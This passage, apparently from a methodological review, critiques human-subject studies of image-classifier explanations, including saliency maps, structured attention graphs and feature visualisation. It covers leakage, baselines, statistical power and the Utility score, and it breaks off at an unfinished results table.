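The formula keeps the leaking items because Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself. A good explanation often makes the answer obvious, and they estimated that explanations written by people leak about 85 percent of the time on one dataset and 97 percent on another. But at 97 percent, a test of 1,000 items has only 30 that don't leak, and those 30 determine half the score. Pruthi and colleagues also point out that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks, and can be high if all but one do. Human participants can't forget an explanation before predicting from the input alone, so a researcher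 would have to collect the three predictions from different people or in a carefully chosen order.

For saliency maps, withholding the map during the test is simpler and gives more protection, but it restricts the study to measuring what people can carry over to new images.

Questions about a changed input allow a compromise. In the counterfactual test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, participants could see the explanation of the original input while they predicted the output for an altered version. They already knew the original output, so an explanation that only repeated it gave them no advantage. Occlusion questions can work the same way. Participants can see the map for the whole photograph, as long as the explanation does not include the confidences they are asked about.

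#### When reading the map is the task

In some studies, participants are supposed to get the answer from the map. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, studied saliency maps for models that connect images with text. These maps should highlight the regions that match a prompt, but existing methods often highlight a dog when the prompt is "cat". The researchers removed the part of the prompt's numerical representation that is shared with related words. They showed heatmaps to 200 people and asked, "Based on the heatmap, which class is the model focusing on?" The choices were two objects in the photograph and "None of them". Participants identified the prompt significantly more often with the modified method than with the standard ones.

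A map that makes the prompt obvious is a success in this task. The upper-half code could also succeed, because participants learned the correct answer after each guess and could have worked out the code. The results are good evidence that the modified maps are easier to read, but the participants never had to predict a model's output for a new image, so their accuracy is not a measure of predictive power. (The paper's term "Linear Semantic Leakage" refers to overlap between the representations of different words, which is a separate matter from leakage of answers.)

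### Comparison groups

Participants can learn a lot from examples without any explanation. Someone who sees ten photographs with the classifier's outputs may notice that every image classified as "wolf" contains snow. To measure this learning, a no-explanation baseline group sees the same training images and outputs as the other groups, but no saliency maps. *Evaluating Explainable AI* claimed to be the first simulation study with such a baseline.

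A group with maps may outperform this baseline only because maps make people look longer or take the task more seriously. Colin and colleagues therefore gave another group uninformative maps, which marked the regions of each photograph that stand out to the eye and were made without using the classifier. If real maps help only by keeping people engaged, these maps should help just as much.

There is evidence that highlighting can have an effect regardless of what is highlighted. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the researchers had chosen the words at random. A similar effect may have occurred in one of Pruthi and colleagues' simpler machine students. With 4,000 training reviews, it matched the classifier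 on 71.1 percent of new reviews without explanations, 75.8 percent with random highlights and 77.4 percent with the trivial ones. The seven genuine methods gave between 74.8 and 79.5 percent. All of the genuine methods would look useful if compared only with the no-explanation figure, but random highlights achieved much of the same gain.

It is hard to make a map that looks plausible but contains no information. Participants may quickly dismiss random blotches, in which case the map no longer controls for engagement. A map of eye-catching regions looks more believable, but those regions often contain the main object, which the classifier may well use. Such a map can also mislead people if the classifier relies on the background. A real map that beats a misleading one may be no better than no map, so the study also needs the no-explanation group.

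An explanation built to reveal the answer, such as the upper-half and lower-half map, can be used to check the test. People who train with it should do no better than the no-explanation group. If they do much better, the explanation is giving away answers, and the other methods' scores are suspect too.

Pruthi and colleagues also ran a small study with people. Thirty crowdworkers, in three groups, read 40 film reviews with highlighted words and then predicted the classifier's output on 20 more without highlights. The classifier was wrong on half the reviews. The crowdworkers' accuracy was 68 percent with LIME, 69 percent with highlights based on the classifier's attention weights, and 75 percent with random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the three kinds of highlighting helped, hurt or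 did nothing.

### Separate groups or the same people twice

People differ in ability and effort, and testing the same people with and without explanations removes much of this variation. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's two scores, then the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

for $n$ people tested twice, and $2\sigma^2/n$ for two separate groups of $n$ people. With a correlation of 0.5, testing 30 people twice is as precise as testing two groups of 60.

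*Evaluating Explainable AI* tested participants twice. They studied examples without explanations and made predictions, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same items again. The paper attributes any improvement to the explanations. Colin and colleagues object that the order was always the same, so practice and a second look at the examples could also have improved the final predictions. Tiredness could have worsened them. Reversing the order for half of the participants would not solve the problem, because they would still remember the explanations when they made predictions without them.

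Colin and colleagues therefore gave each participant only one condition. This also lets researchers add a new explanation method later without retesting everyone, provided they recruit similar people. Another solution is to keep the repeated test and add a group that gets no explanations in either round. That group's improvement estimates the effect of practice, and researchers can subtract it from the other groups' improvement.

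*Evaluating Explainable AI* found modest gains even with practice included. Thirty-two undergraduates made over 2,100 predictions about two classifiers, one for film reviews and one that estimated people's income from tabular data. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points on the income data (p = 0.014). Prototype explanations, which compare an input with a similar known case, raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). The other 18 comparisons in the paper's two main analyses were not significant. The two positive results are tentative, because about one comparison in 20 would reach p < 0.05 by chance if no method had any effect.

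#### Practice items and attention checks

Online participants sometimes click through a study without reading it, and their guesses pull every group's score towards chance. Colin and colleagues filtered out such participants with a simplified practice version, then a quiz on the instructions, and later a catch trial in each test. The catch trial repeated a training image whose answer was still on the screen, so failing it suggested inattention rather than a poor understanding of the classifier.

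Bilgiç and colleagues used one especially clear heatmap as their attention check, and 98 percent of participants passed. This kind of check tests more than attention, because an attentive person who misreads heatmaps could fail it. Removing such people would raise the average score.

Exclusions can also bias a comparison if they happen after participants are assigned to groups. Suppose a confusing type of map causes weaker participants to fail the checks. Those who remain are more able than average, so the map looks better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by giving the practice and quizzes before assignment, and can reveal any later imbalance by reporting how many people each group lost.

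### A saliency-map study with a 2 by 2 design

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people predict a convolutional network's output on new photographs. They retrained the network, VGG16, to detect 20 kinds of object. They deliberately did not tune it for the best possible accuracy, so that people could learn about both its strengths and its failures. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the network's output back through its layers to the pixels.

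The study divided participants into four groups according to whether they saw saliency maps and whether they saw the network's scores for its top ten classes. This 2 by 2 design uses participants efficiently because each one contributes to both comparisons. It can also show whether maps work better when people see the scores too.

Each of the 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether the network would detect an animal in the same 14 test photographs. The animal was a cat in half of the test and a horse in the other half. Before each prediction, participants saw 12 similar training images: six in which the network had correctly detected the animal, three in which it had missed the animal and three in which it had detected one that wasn't there. The maps and scores appeared only beside these examples. Participants earned an extra 50 pence for each correct answer. The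 researchers chose test photographs with middling scores because people in pilot studies found low-scoring ones almost impossible to predict and high-scoring ones easy.

Participants who saw saliency maps were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for those who did not (standard deviations 11.0 and 10.8 points, p = 0.045). Showing the scores had no significant effect (p = 0.169), and there was no sign that maps and scores worked better together (p = 0.807). The maps shifted participants' attention toward features that a map could highlight, such as ears and legs. These made up 83.9 percent of the image features that participants thought the network used, compared with 54.6 percent in the groups without maps. Noticing these features evidently gave people only limited help in predicting the output.

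The choice of test images makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret:

| Test photographs | Number | Average accuracy of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Animal present, network detects it | 6 | 79.4% |
| Animal absent, network detects it anyway | 4 | 46.9% |
| Animal present, network misses it | 4 | 36.7% |
| Animal absent, network does not detect it | 0 | – |

A participant who only looked for the animal would have scored 6 out of 14, or 43 percent. One who always answered that the network would detect the animal would have scored 10 out of 14, or 71 percent, well above the average with saliency maps. Participants could not have known this, but anything that made them say "yes" more often would have tended to raise their scores. Including the fourth type of photograph in equal numbers would have removed the problem.

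Participants probably did not shift towards answering "yes", though. In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give accuracies of 49.2 percent on false detections and 43.8 percent on misses, both higher than in the table. These may be the figures for participants with maps, since they fit that group's overall average. If so, most of the improvement came from the misses, where the correct answer was "no". The study had no uninformative map, so greater engagement could still explain the gain.

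### How many participants a study needs

A difference of 5.6 points is less than one photograph out of 14, so it takes a fairly large study to detect it reliably. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, meaning that if the difference is real, the study has an 80 percent chance of finding it statistically significant. For two separate groups and the usual 5 percent threshold, the number of people needed in each is approximately

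$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the power. With $\sigma = 11$ and $\Delta = 5.6$,

$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 121}{31.4} \approx 60.$$

Alqaraawi and colleagues had about half as many. Their analysis reports 60 residual degrees of freedom, which with four groups means 64 participants (60 plus 4), about 32 with maps and 32 without. With groups of this size, the power to detect a true difference of 5.6 points is only about 50 percent.

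Low power also makes a significant result less trustworthy. In a study of this size, only a difference of at least 5.5 points is significant. If the true benefit of the maps were 3 points, the study would usually miss it, and any significant benefit it found would be an overestimate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the observed difference runs from about 0.1 to 11 points, so the maps may have had almost no effect or a substantial one.

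Researchers planning a new study should set $\Delta$ to the smallest difference that would matter in practice rather than to an earlier estimate, which may be too high. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 210 people per group. If scores varied as much in Pruthi and colleagues' human study, its groups of ten could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. The lack of a significant result there is therefore weak evidence on whether the explanations helped.

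Asking each person more questions can reduce the number of people needed. With 14 questions and accuracies like those in the table, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 points even if all participants were equally good, so chance could explain almost all of the observed 11 points. If it does, doubling the test to 28 photographs would cut the standard deviation to about 8 points and the required number to about 30 per group. A longer test risks tiring people, which is why Alqaraawi and colleagues kept their sessions under 40 minutes.

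Using more photographs would also help show whether the benefit extends to other images of cats and horses, which adding participants cannot do. Everyone in the study judged the same 14 images, which keeps the groups comparable, but the p-value reflects only the variation between people. *Evaluating Explainable AI* accounted for both sources of variation by resampling participants and test items when it calculated its confidence intervals. The intervals typically extended 8 to 13 points either side of the estimate, a more realistic measure of the uncertainty in such small studies.

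## Comparing explanations with questions about hidden regions

Shitole and colleagues used occlusion questions to compare three explanations of the classifier VGGNet. Two were saliency maps, made with Grad-CAM and I-GOS. The third was a structured attention graph (SAG), a diagram they designed to show the classifier's confidence for many combinations of patches. People with a SAG answered 86 percent of the questions correctly, while people with a saliency map got little more than half right. Later studies of hidden regions, which used other networks and mostly other explanations, found smaller benefits or none.

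### Building a structured attention graph

A SAG starts from several minimal sufficient explanations, the smallest sets of patches that alone keep at least 90 percent of the classifier's confidence in the whole image. There are far too many sets to try them all, so Shitole and colleagues used beam search, which grows a fixed number of candidate sets at once and drops the weakest at every step. With 15 candidates, the procedure is:

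1. Rank the 49 patches with a saliency map, and start 15 sets that each contain one of the 15 highest-ranked patches.
2. Extend each set in 15 ways, by adding one of the highest-ranked patches it lacks. Run the classifier on all the resulting sets, with the other patches blacked out, and keep the 15 with the highest confidence.
3. Repeat step 2 until the sets reach 90 percent of the confidence for the whole image.
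4. Choose three of the sufficient sets that overlap as little as possible.
5. Remove one patch at a time from each of the three and run the classifier on what remains. Continue removing patches from each result unless its confidence is below 40 percent.

Finding a set of ten patches takes nine rounds of step 2, or about 2,000 runs of the classifier. There are 8.2 billion ways to choose ten patches out of 49.

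The search usually returns many sets that differ by only a few patches, and a viewer would learn little from three near-copies. The program therefore picks the three one by one. If $S$ contains the sets it has already picked, the next pick is the candidate $y$ with the smallest value of

$$\max_{z \in S} |y \cap z|,$$

which is the largest number of patches that $y$ shares with any set in $S$. The cut-off in step 5 keeps the diagram readable, because a set of four patches contains 14 smaller sets and a set of ten contains 1,022.

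The finished diagram has the three sufficient sets at the top, with arrows leading down to smaller sets. Each set appears as a partly covered picture with the classifier's confidence. A large drop in confidence along an arrow suggests that the removed patch was important in that combination.

In one example from Shitole and colleagues, VGGNet classifies a photograph of a seashore as a shopping cart, apparently because a fence on the coast looks like one. Its confidence is over 83 percent when the fence and its reflection are visible, and 52 percent when only the fence is visible. The reflection alone is not enough for the classification. A heatmap could mark both regions, but a viewer could not tell from it how much confidence would remain without the reflection.

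### How much of an image the classifier needs

Shitole and colleagues ran the search on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For about 80 percent of the images, they found a sufficient set of at most ten patches, or a fifth of the image. The true percentage may be higher, since the search tries only a tiny share of the possible sets. The ten patches that Grad-CAM or I-GOS ranked highest were sufficient for only about half of the images. This comparison favours beam search because it checks the classifier's confidence at every step and stops when the confidence reaches the threshold.

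Shitole and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how many images have more than one sufficient set. For their widest search, they report an average of 1.87 sets per image that share no patches, with two the most common number. But their breakdown of the same search shows 79 percent of images with one such set and only 15 percent with two. If the breakdown is right, most images have little of the variety that SAGs are designed to show, at least when the sets cannot share patches.

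Their results for ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2016, were similar, with slightly fewer sets per image. Building a SAG with the widest search took about 38 seconds per image on one graphics processor, compared with 4 seconds for Grad-CAM and 5 for I-GOS.

### The user study

Shitole and colleagues paid 60 engineering students 10 dollars each to take part. They randomly assigned the students to SAG, I-GOS or Grad-CAM and gave them a short tutorial on image classification and saliency maps.

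For each of ten ImageNet photographs, students then saw VGGNet's classification and two partly covered versions of the picture. They guessed which version VGGNet would be more likely to put in the same class and rated how sure they were from 0 to 100. Then they saw the explanation and answered the same question again. Neither version was in the SAG. Students in the SAG group could click on a version to highlight every set in the graph that shared patches with it.

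The scores below are for the second attempt, with the explanation visible. Someone who guessed would get 5 out of 10 on average.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 10 | Standard deviation | 95% confidence interval for the mean | p-value against guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | 8.6 | 1.70 | 7.8 to 9.4 | below 0.0001 |
| I-GOS | 5.4 | 1.19 | 4.8 to 6.0 | 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.3 | 1.03 | 4.8 to 5.8 | 0.21 |

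The last two columns assume 20 students per group. For I-GOS, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{5.4 - 5}{1.188/\sqrt{20}} \approx 1.5,$$

and it would need to exceed about 2.1 to be significant. Neither saliency-map group did significantly better than guessing. Combining the two groups gives an average of 5.35 and a p-value of about 0.05, so there may have been a slight advantage, but the maps were clearly of little use for these questions. The difference between SAG and each saliency map was highly significant (p < 0.0001).

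*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the same group's retrospective, reports that accuracy rose from 57 percent without an explanation to 86 percent with a SAG. With either saliency map, it fell slightly, though not significantly. The saliency-map groups also answered every question twice, so if a second look at the pictures were enough to improve the answers, these groups should have improved too.

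Students with a SAG were also more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, whereas students with saliency maps were about equally confident in both. SAGs took longer to use, but across the whole study, students who spent more time on the questions did not necessarily score higher.

Shitole and colleagues then recruited 40 more students to test two reduced versions of the SAG, one without the highlighting and one that kept the highlighting but showed only the three sufficient sets, without the smaller sets below them. Both groups scored significantly lower than the group with the full SAG (p < 0.0001). Students who saw the graph without highlighting still scored significantly higher than those who saw I-GOS (p = 0.0012) or Grad-CAM (p = 0.0004), although they took longer to interpret it than students with the full version did.

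### Shared mistakes among saliency-map users

The students with saliency maps averaged near 5, as they would by answering at random, but their scores varied less than random answers usually would. Independent guessing would give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 1.58$. The two groups had standard deviations of 1.19 and 1.03, and groups of this size would rarely vary so little by chance (p ≈ 0.004 for both together).

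The likely reason is that students tended to agree with each other, even on questions that most of them got wrong. This could happen if the maps, or the students' own ideas about the objects, pointed clearly to one answer that was sometimes false. The retrospective similarly suggests that saliency maps may have misled people into focusing on a single explanation.

The scores could only be this tightly grouped if the share of students who answered correctly varied a great deal between questions, with a standard deviation of roughly a third. With only ten questions, the average for saliency maps could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower on another set of photographs. The small p-values don't reflect this uncertainty, because they are based on differences between students. The SAG group's 32-point lead is too large to dismiss, since all groups answered the same kind of question, but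 its size on other images is uncertain.

The choice of images also limits how far the result generalizes. According to the retrospective, the task concerned images with multiple explanations, where a single saliency map leaves out the most. SAGs may have a smaller advantage on images with only one sufficient set.

### Looking up answers in the graph

Students who used SAGs may have answered many of the questions by looking up numbers that saliency-map users did not have. A SAG displays the classifier's confidence for partly covered versions of the photograph, and the questions were about its confidence for other partly covered versions of the same photograph. A student could click on each option, read the confidences of the sets that overlapped with it, and choose the option with the higher numbers, without knowing which features VGGNet uses to recognize a goldfinch.

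This differs from the leakage problem in forward simulation, because the SAG did not contain the answer. Both options were new, so students had to combine several entries or reason from a smaller set to a larger one. The difficulty depended on how closely the options resembled sets in the graph. If an option was a sufficient set with one extra patch, the student only had to assume that the extra patch did no harm. If it combined parts of several sets, the student had to work out which patches depended on each other. Shitole and colleagues do not report how similar the options were to the displayed sets.

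The reduced versions of the SAG help only a little in telling whether students looked up numbers or built a mental picture of the classifier. Scores fell without the highlighting, so part of the benefit came from help in finding the relevant entries. But students with the plain graph still did better than those with saliency maps, so they could use the information without this help. Scores also fell without the smaller sets, which shows that students used the confidences lower in the graph, but students using either approach would do worse without those confidences.

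Comparing the students with a simple program could separate these possibilities better. The program would choose the option that shares the most patches with a high-confidence set in the graph, using no other information about the image. If it also scored around 8.6, the students' result would show that SAGs are good reference tables, but not that people had learned how the classifier works. If it scored much lower, the students must have been doing more than counting shared patches. Another test would remove the SAG before asking the questions, as studies of forward simulation do with saliency maps.

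The researchers were testing their own method and chose the task, images and interface, which is some reason for caution. However, the same group had also developed I-GOS, one of the two methods that did badly. The four-patch example also gives a reason to expect poor results from Grad-CAM and I-GOS, because a map with one value per patch could not show which patches worked together.

### Saliency maps and blurred regions

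Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, instead asked whether blurring part of a photograph would change the classifier's prediction. They trained their classifier, ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to detect whether a photograph contained a bus or train. The blurred area was randomly positioned and covered 36 percent of the image (60 percent of its width and 60 percent of its height).

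All participants had some experience with machine learning. They studied 32 pairs of original and blurred photographs, with the classifier's prediction for each, and then answered 12 questions about new pairs, knowing the prediction for the original photograph in each. Some participants saw saliency maps only during training, some saw them throughout, and a separate group saw none.

Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, Im and colleagues tested an artificial "oracle" map, drawn by simple rules. If the classifier had detected a bus or train, the oracle highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangle if the photograph had no vehicle. If the classifier had not detected one, the oracle highlighted random spots across the image. The spots hinted that blurring never changed a negative prediction. For positive predictions, participants still had to judge whether the blur hid enough of the vehicle, so the oracle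 revealed only some of the answers.

Without any map, participants answered 56.9 percent of the questions correctly. The other groups scored as follows:

| Map | Shown only during training | Shown throughout |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.1% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 54.2% | 68.1% |

None of these scores was significantly different from 56.9 percent. The smallest p-value was 0.171, for the oracle shown throughout.

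The study had only 42 participants after one exclusion, or about six people and 72 answers per group. If all the answers were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect would be about −15 to +18 percentage points for Grad-CAM shown throughout, and about −5 to +27 for the oracle shown throughout. The true intervals are probably wider, because answers from the same person tend to be related. Im and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have detected very small improvements, but the study could easily have missed moderate ones too. It would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit only if the true difference was at least roughly 23 points.

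Together, the four groups with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps scored about 62 percent, 5 to 6 points above the group without maps. The interval for this difference runs from roughly −7 to +18 points, which is compatible with no effect and with the modest benefit that Alqaraawi and colleagues found for new photographs. The result is hard to reconcile with a benefit as large as the 29 points for SAGs, although the questions were different.

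The questions may also have rewarded always answering "no change". Half of the photographs contained no bus or train, and blurring did not change the classifier's negative predictions. If the classifier was right about most of these photographs, "no change" was the correct answer to nearly half of the questions. It was also correct whenever the classifier still recognised a bus or train under the blur. Someone who always gave this answer might therefore have done better than most of the groups.

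Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe how the classifier worked. Five of the six people without maps mentioned that negative predictions did not change, compared with only three of the 24 people with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and four of the 12 with the oracle. The difference between the first two groups is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.002 by Fisher's exact test), but the researchers had to interpret free-text answers, and the comparison was chosen after looking at them. The difference suggests that people who study heatmaps can miss a simple pattern in the predictions. One participant with Grad-CAM thought that the classifier looked for streaks of similar colour. Noticing the pattern was apparently not enough for a high score, since the group without maps still got 43 percent of the questions wrong.

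Maps may even have made participants less accurate in another of the study's tasks. Participants saw a photograph and had to choose which of two classifiers was more likely to be right about it. They were correct 67.8 percent of the time without maps and 48.9 percent when SmoothGrad maps were visible throughout (p = 0.010). The p-value was slightly above the threshold of 0.0083 that Im and colleagues had set to allow for six comparisons.

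### Predicting the response of a single unit

Other researchers have used occlusion questions to evaluate feature visualisation, which explains one unit inside a network instead of one classification. A unit here is a channel, and its activation is the channel's average response over the image. To visualise the unit, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activation. This produces a synthetic image that shows what the unit responds to most strongly.

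Supporters of feature visualisation argue that synthetic images isolate the cause of a unit's response. If the photographs that strongly activate a unit all contained dogs' faces, for example, a viewer could not tell whether the unit responds to the whole face or just the eyes, because the two nearly always appear together. A synthetic image could contain only eyes. If this argument is correct, people who see synthetic images should be better at predicting how the unit responds when a square covers the eyes.

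Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with 18 units of InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2015. Crowdworkers saw nine reference images for a unit and two copies of a new photograph, each with a square hiding a different region, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. The reference images were synthetic for one group, strongly activating ImageNet photographs for another, a mixture of both for a third, and photographs with everything blurred except the most important square for a fourth. A fifth group did the task without reference images. Each group had 50 people, who answered 18 questions each.

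People who saw no reference images were right 60 percent of the time, and people who saw any of the four kinds were right 66 to 68 percent of the time. Each kind led to significantly higher scores than no images, but the four kinds did not differ significantly from one another. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points, so synthetic images could have a small advantage, but a large one is unlikely.

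Lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, answered all the questions themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers. Crowdworkers also had to pass several checks, including easy catch trials and a minimum time spent on the instructions.

Simple strategies that ignored the unit did almost as well as people with reference images, and one may have done better. Choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible was correct 63 percent of the time, averaged over the separate judgements of three researchers. When Zimmermann and colleagues combined the three judgements by majority vote, accuracy rose to 70 percent, higher than that of any group of crowdworkers. The main object was unclear in about a third of the photographs, and the calculation used random choices for those.

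The crowdworkers' answers also suggest that they relied partly on what stood out in the photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues compared the answers with simple strategies, and the closest match was choosing the copy in which the square hid the less eye-catching region. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. But no kappa value was above 0.40, so people were not all following one rule.

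Performance varied far more between units than between kinds of reference image. Crowdworkers did well on one unit that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, which was easy to see in both the reference images and the test photographs. On most units they scored near or just above chance, and on one they scored clearly below it. The average of 67 percent therefore combines a few units that people understood fairly well with many that they hardly understood.

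#### Whole photographs are easier

People do much better when they choose between two different photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two photographs would strongly activate a unit of the same network. In their first experiment, ten participants were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 percent with natural reference photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. Participants were also faster and more confident with the natural photographs.

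A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking. With a single reference image, accuracy was about 65 percent for synthetic images and 73 percent for photographs. With nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least, accuracy was 72 percent for synthetic images and 91 percent for photographs. Experts in neural networks did no better than lay people.

Someone can recognise that a photograph resembles the reference images without knowing which part the unit responds to. If all the reference photographs show dogs, it is easy to choose the new photograph with a dog, but harder to predict whether covering the eyes or the ears would change the unit's response more. This could explain why natural photographs lost their advantage in the occlusion task.

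The two tasks also differed in other ways. Borowski and colleagues paired a photograph that activated the unit very strongly with one that activated it very weakly. Zimmermann and colleagues used two copies of the same photograph with different parts covered, which are usually much more alike. Borowski and colleagues also showed weakly activating reference images, which Zimmermann and colleagues did not, and some participants said these images were important for their decisions. The drop from 92 percent to about 67 percent therefore does not measure only the difference between knowing what a unit responds to and knowing where that feature is in an image.

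### Visualising classes in newer networks

The older method of feature visualisation tends to give noisy, unrecognisable images for networks deeper than those of the mid-2010s. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called MACO to fix this. MACO treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines its position). People rely mainly on phase to recognise objects.

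MACO sets the magnitudes $r$ to their average over natural photographs and adjusts only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^\star = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[L\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the wave patterns back into an image, $\tau$ randomly crops it and adds noise, and $L$ is the unit's activation. Fixing the magnitudes prevents the program from filling the image with the fine, high-contrast patterns that spoil the older visualisations.

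Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people online and closely followed Zimmermann and colleagues' procedure. Participants saw MACO images, MACO images with a mask that faded out the less important parts, images from the older method, or no images. Everyone answered 57 questions about three networks: VGG16 (2014), ResNet50 (2016) and ViT (2021), a transformer rather than a convolutional network. The units came from the output layer, so each corresponded to a class such as peacock, broccoli or computer mouse.

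The original questions were far too easy when asked about the output layer. In a pilot study with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had, where they reduced the activation most and least. Participants who saw no visualisations answered 83 percent of the questions correctly, because one square often covered the object and the second covered only background. For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved the second square onto another object or another part of the same object.

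People answered correctly significantly more often with either kind of MACO image than with no images or with the older method. Fel and colleagues report that, compared with no images, MACO raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.69 with the mask and by 0.92 without it. For someone who was right 60 percent of the time without images, these changes would raise accuracy to about 75 and 79 percent.

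Accuracy with the older method did not differ significantly from accuracy with no images. The method's estimated effect was a log-odds change of 0.26, which would raise accuracy from 60 to 66 percent. Zimmermann and colleagues found a significant improvement of almost the same size, from 60 to 67 percent.

ViT was the hardest network to predict. Someone who predicted ResNet50 correctly 75 percent of the time would predict ViT correctly about 65 percent of the time. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks and the older method does not. However, their final statistical model assumes that each kind of visualisation helps equally with all three networks. A model without this assumption fitted almost equally well, so the published analysis does not settle whether MACO's advantage depends on the network.

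The analysis also left out 17 participants who scored significantly below chance (about 21 or fewer correct answers out of 57). Some may have misunderstood the question and consistently chosen the wrong copy. But a misleading visualisation could also lead people to score below chance, and removing those participants would then make the visualisation look better than it was. A breakdown of the exclusions by group would show whether this was a problem.

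MACO's benefit may come mostly from telling people which class the question is about. Participants without images saw two copies of a photograph of two objects, with a different object covered in each copy, and could not tell which object mattered. Participants who recognised a peacock in the MACO image could choose the copy in which the peacock was still visible. Giving them the word "peacock" might have worked just as well. If so, the result would still show that MACO images are easier to recognise than older ones, but not that people had learned which features the network uses to detect peacocks. The study also had no group with natural photographs, which had matched or beaten synthetic images in the earlier experiments.

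Researchers still use this kind of question. Participants in a survey for *VITAL* (2025), which presents another feature visualisation method, also had to predict how occlusions affect the activity of specific parts of a network. When the part is an output unit, a comparison group that sees only the class name would show whether the visualisation improves predictions beyond what the name allows. Questions that occlude two parts of the same object, such as a peacock's head and its tail, would make the name less useful and test more directly what people have learned about the network.

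## Comparing explanations with predictions on new images

Other studies have used forward simulation, in which people predict the classifier's output for new photographs. Colin and colleagues ran an unusually large study of this kind, testing six saliency methods on three classification tasks. Saliency maps helped people in two tasks but not in the third, and the researchers then tried to find out why.

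### Three rounds of training and testing

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid each $1.40 for five to eight minutes' work. Each person did one task in one of eight conditions. Six groups each saw saliency maps from a different method. A seventh group saw uninformative maps of eye-catching regions, and the eighth saw no maps.

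In each of a session's three rounds, participants studied five training images with the classifier's outputs and, except in the no-explanation group, a map for each image. They then saw seven new images without maps or outputs and predicted which of two classes the classifier would choose. They could still see that round's training images while predicting. Participants never saw the true labels, which could have biased their answers. *Evaluating Explainable AI* had shown true labels during training.

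A single wrong answer in the quiz or on a catch trial disqualified a participant. The analyses cover 723 people, or about 30 per condition in each task.

### The Utility score

Let $\psi^{(K)}$ be a person who has studied $K$ training images with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}$ a person who has studied the same images without them. (The zero refers to the explanations, since both people see $K$ images.) Colin and colleagues define

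$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\Pr\big[\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big]}{\Pr\big[\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big]},$$

where $x$ is a new image. A value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The three rounds give Utility-5, Utility-10 and Utility-15, and the overall Utility combines them.

In the task with huskies and wolves, participants who trained with Grad-CAM scored 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 percent in the three rounds. The no-explanation baseline was 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 percent. Grad-CAM's Utility is therefore

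$$\frac{77.6 + 85.7 + 84.1}{55.7 + 66.2 + 62.9} = \frac{247.4}{184.8} \approx 1.34.$$

Formally, Utility is the area under the Utility-$K$ curve. Connecting the three points with straight lines and dividing the area by the range of $K$ would count the middle round twice and give 1.33. The published scores fit the simpler calculation above.

Comparing Utility ratios across tasks can mislead when their baselines differ. The baseline averaged 61.6 percent for huskies and wolves, so perfect predictions would give a Utility of 1.62. In the leaf task, the baseline was 75.2 percent and the highest possible Utility was 1.33, so no explanation in that task could have matched Grad-CAM's 1.34.

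The choice of scale can reverse a comparison. SmoothGrad's Utility was higher for huskies and wolves (1.20) than for leaves (1.13), but it removed a smaller share of the baseline group's errors there (32 percent, compared with 40 percent for leaves). Neither scale is the correct one, and readers need the accuracies themselves to see how each group performed.

Every Utility in a task is also divided by the same baseline group's score. If the 30 or so people in that group happened to perform poorly, all six methods would look better than they are. For the husky and wolf task, the published test statistic implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 14 points, which gives Grad-CAM's Utility of 1.34 a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 1.5.

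### Results on the three tasks

The table gives each group's accuracy averaged over the three rounds, followed by its Utility. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the no-explanation baseline.

| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
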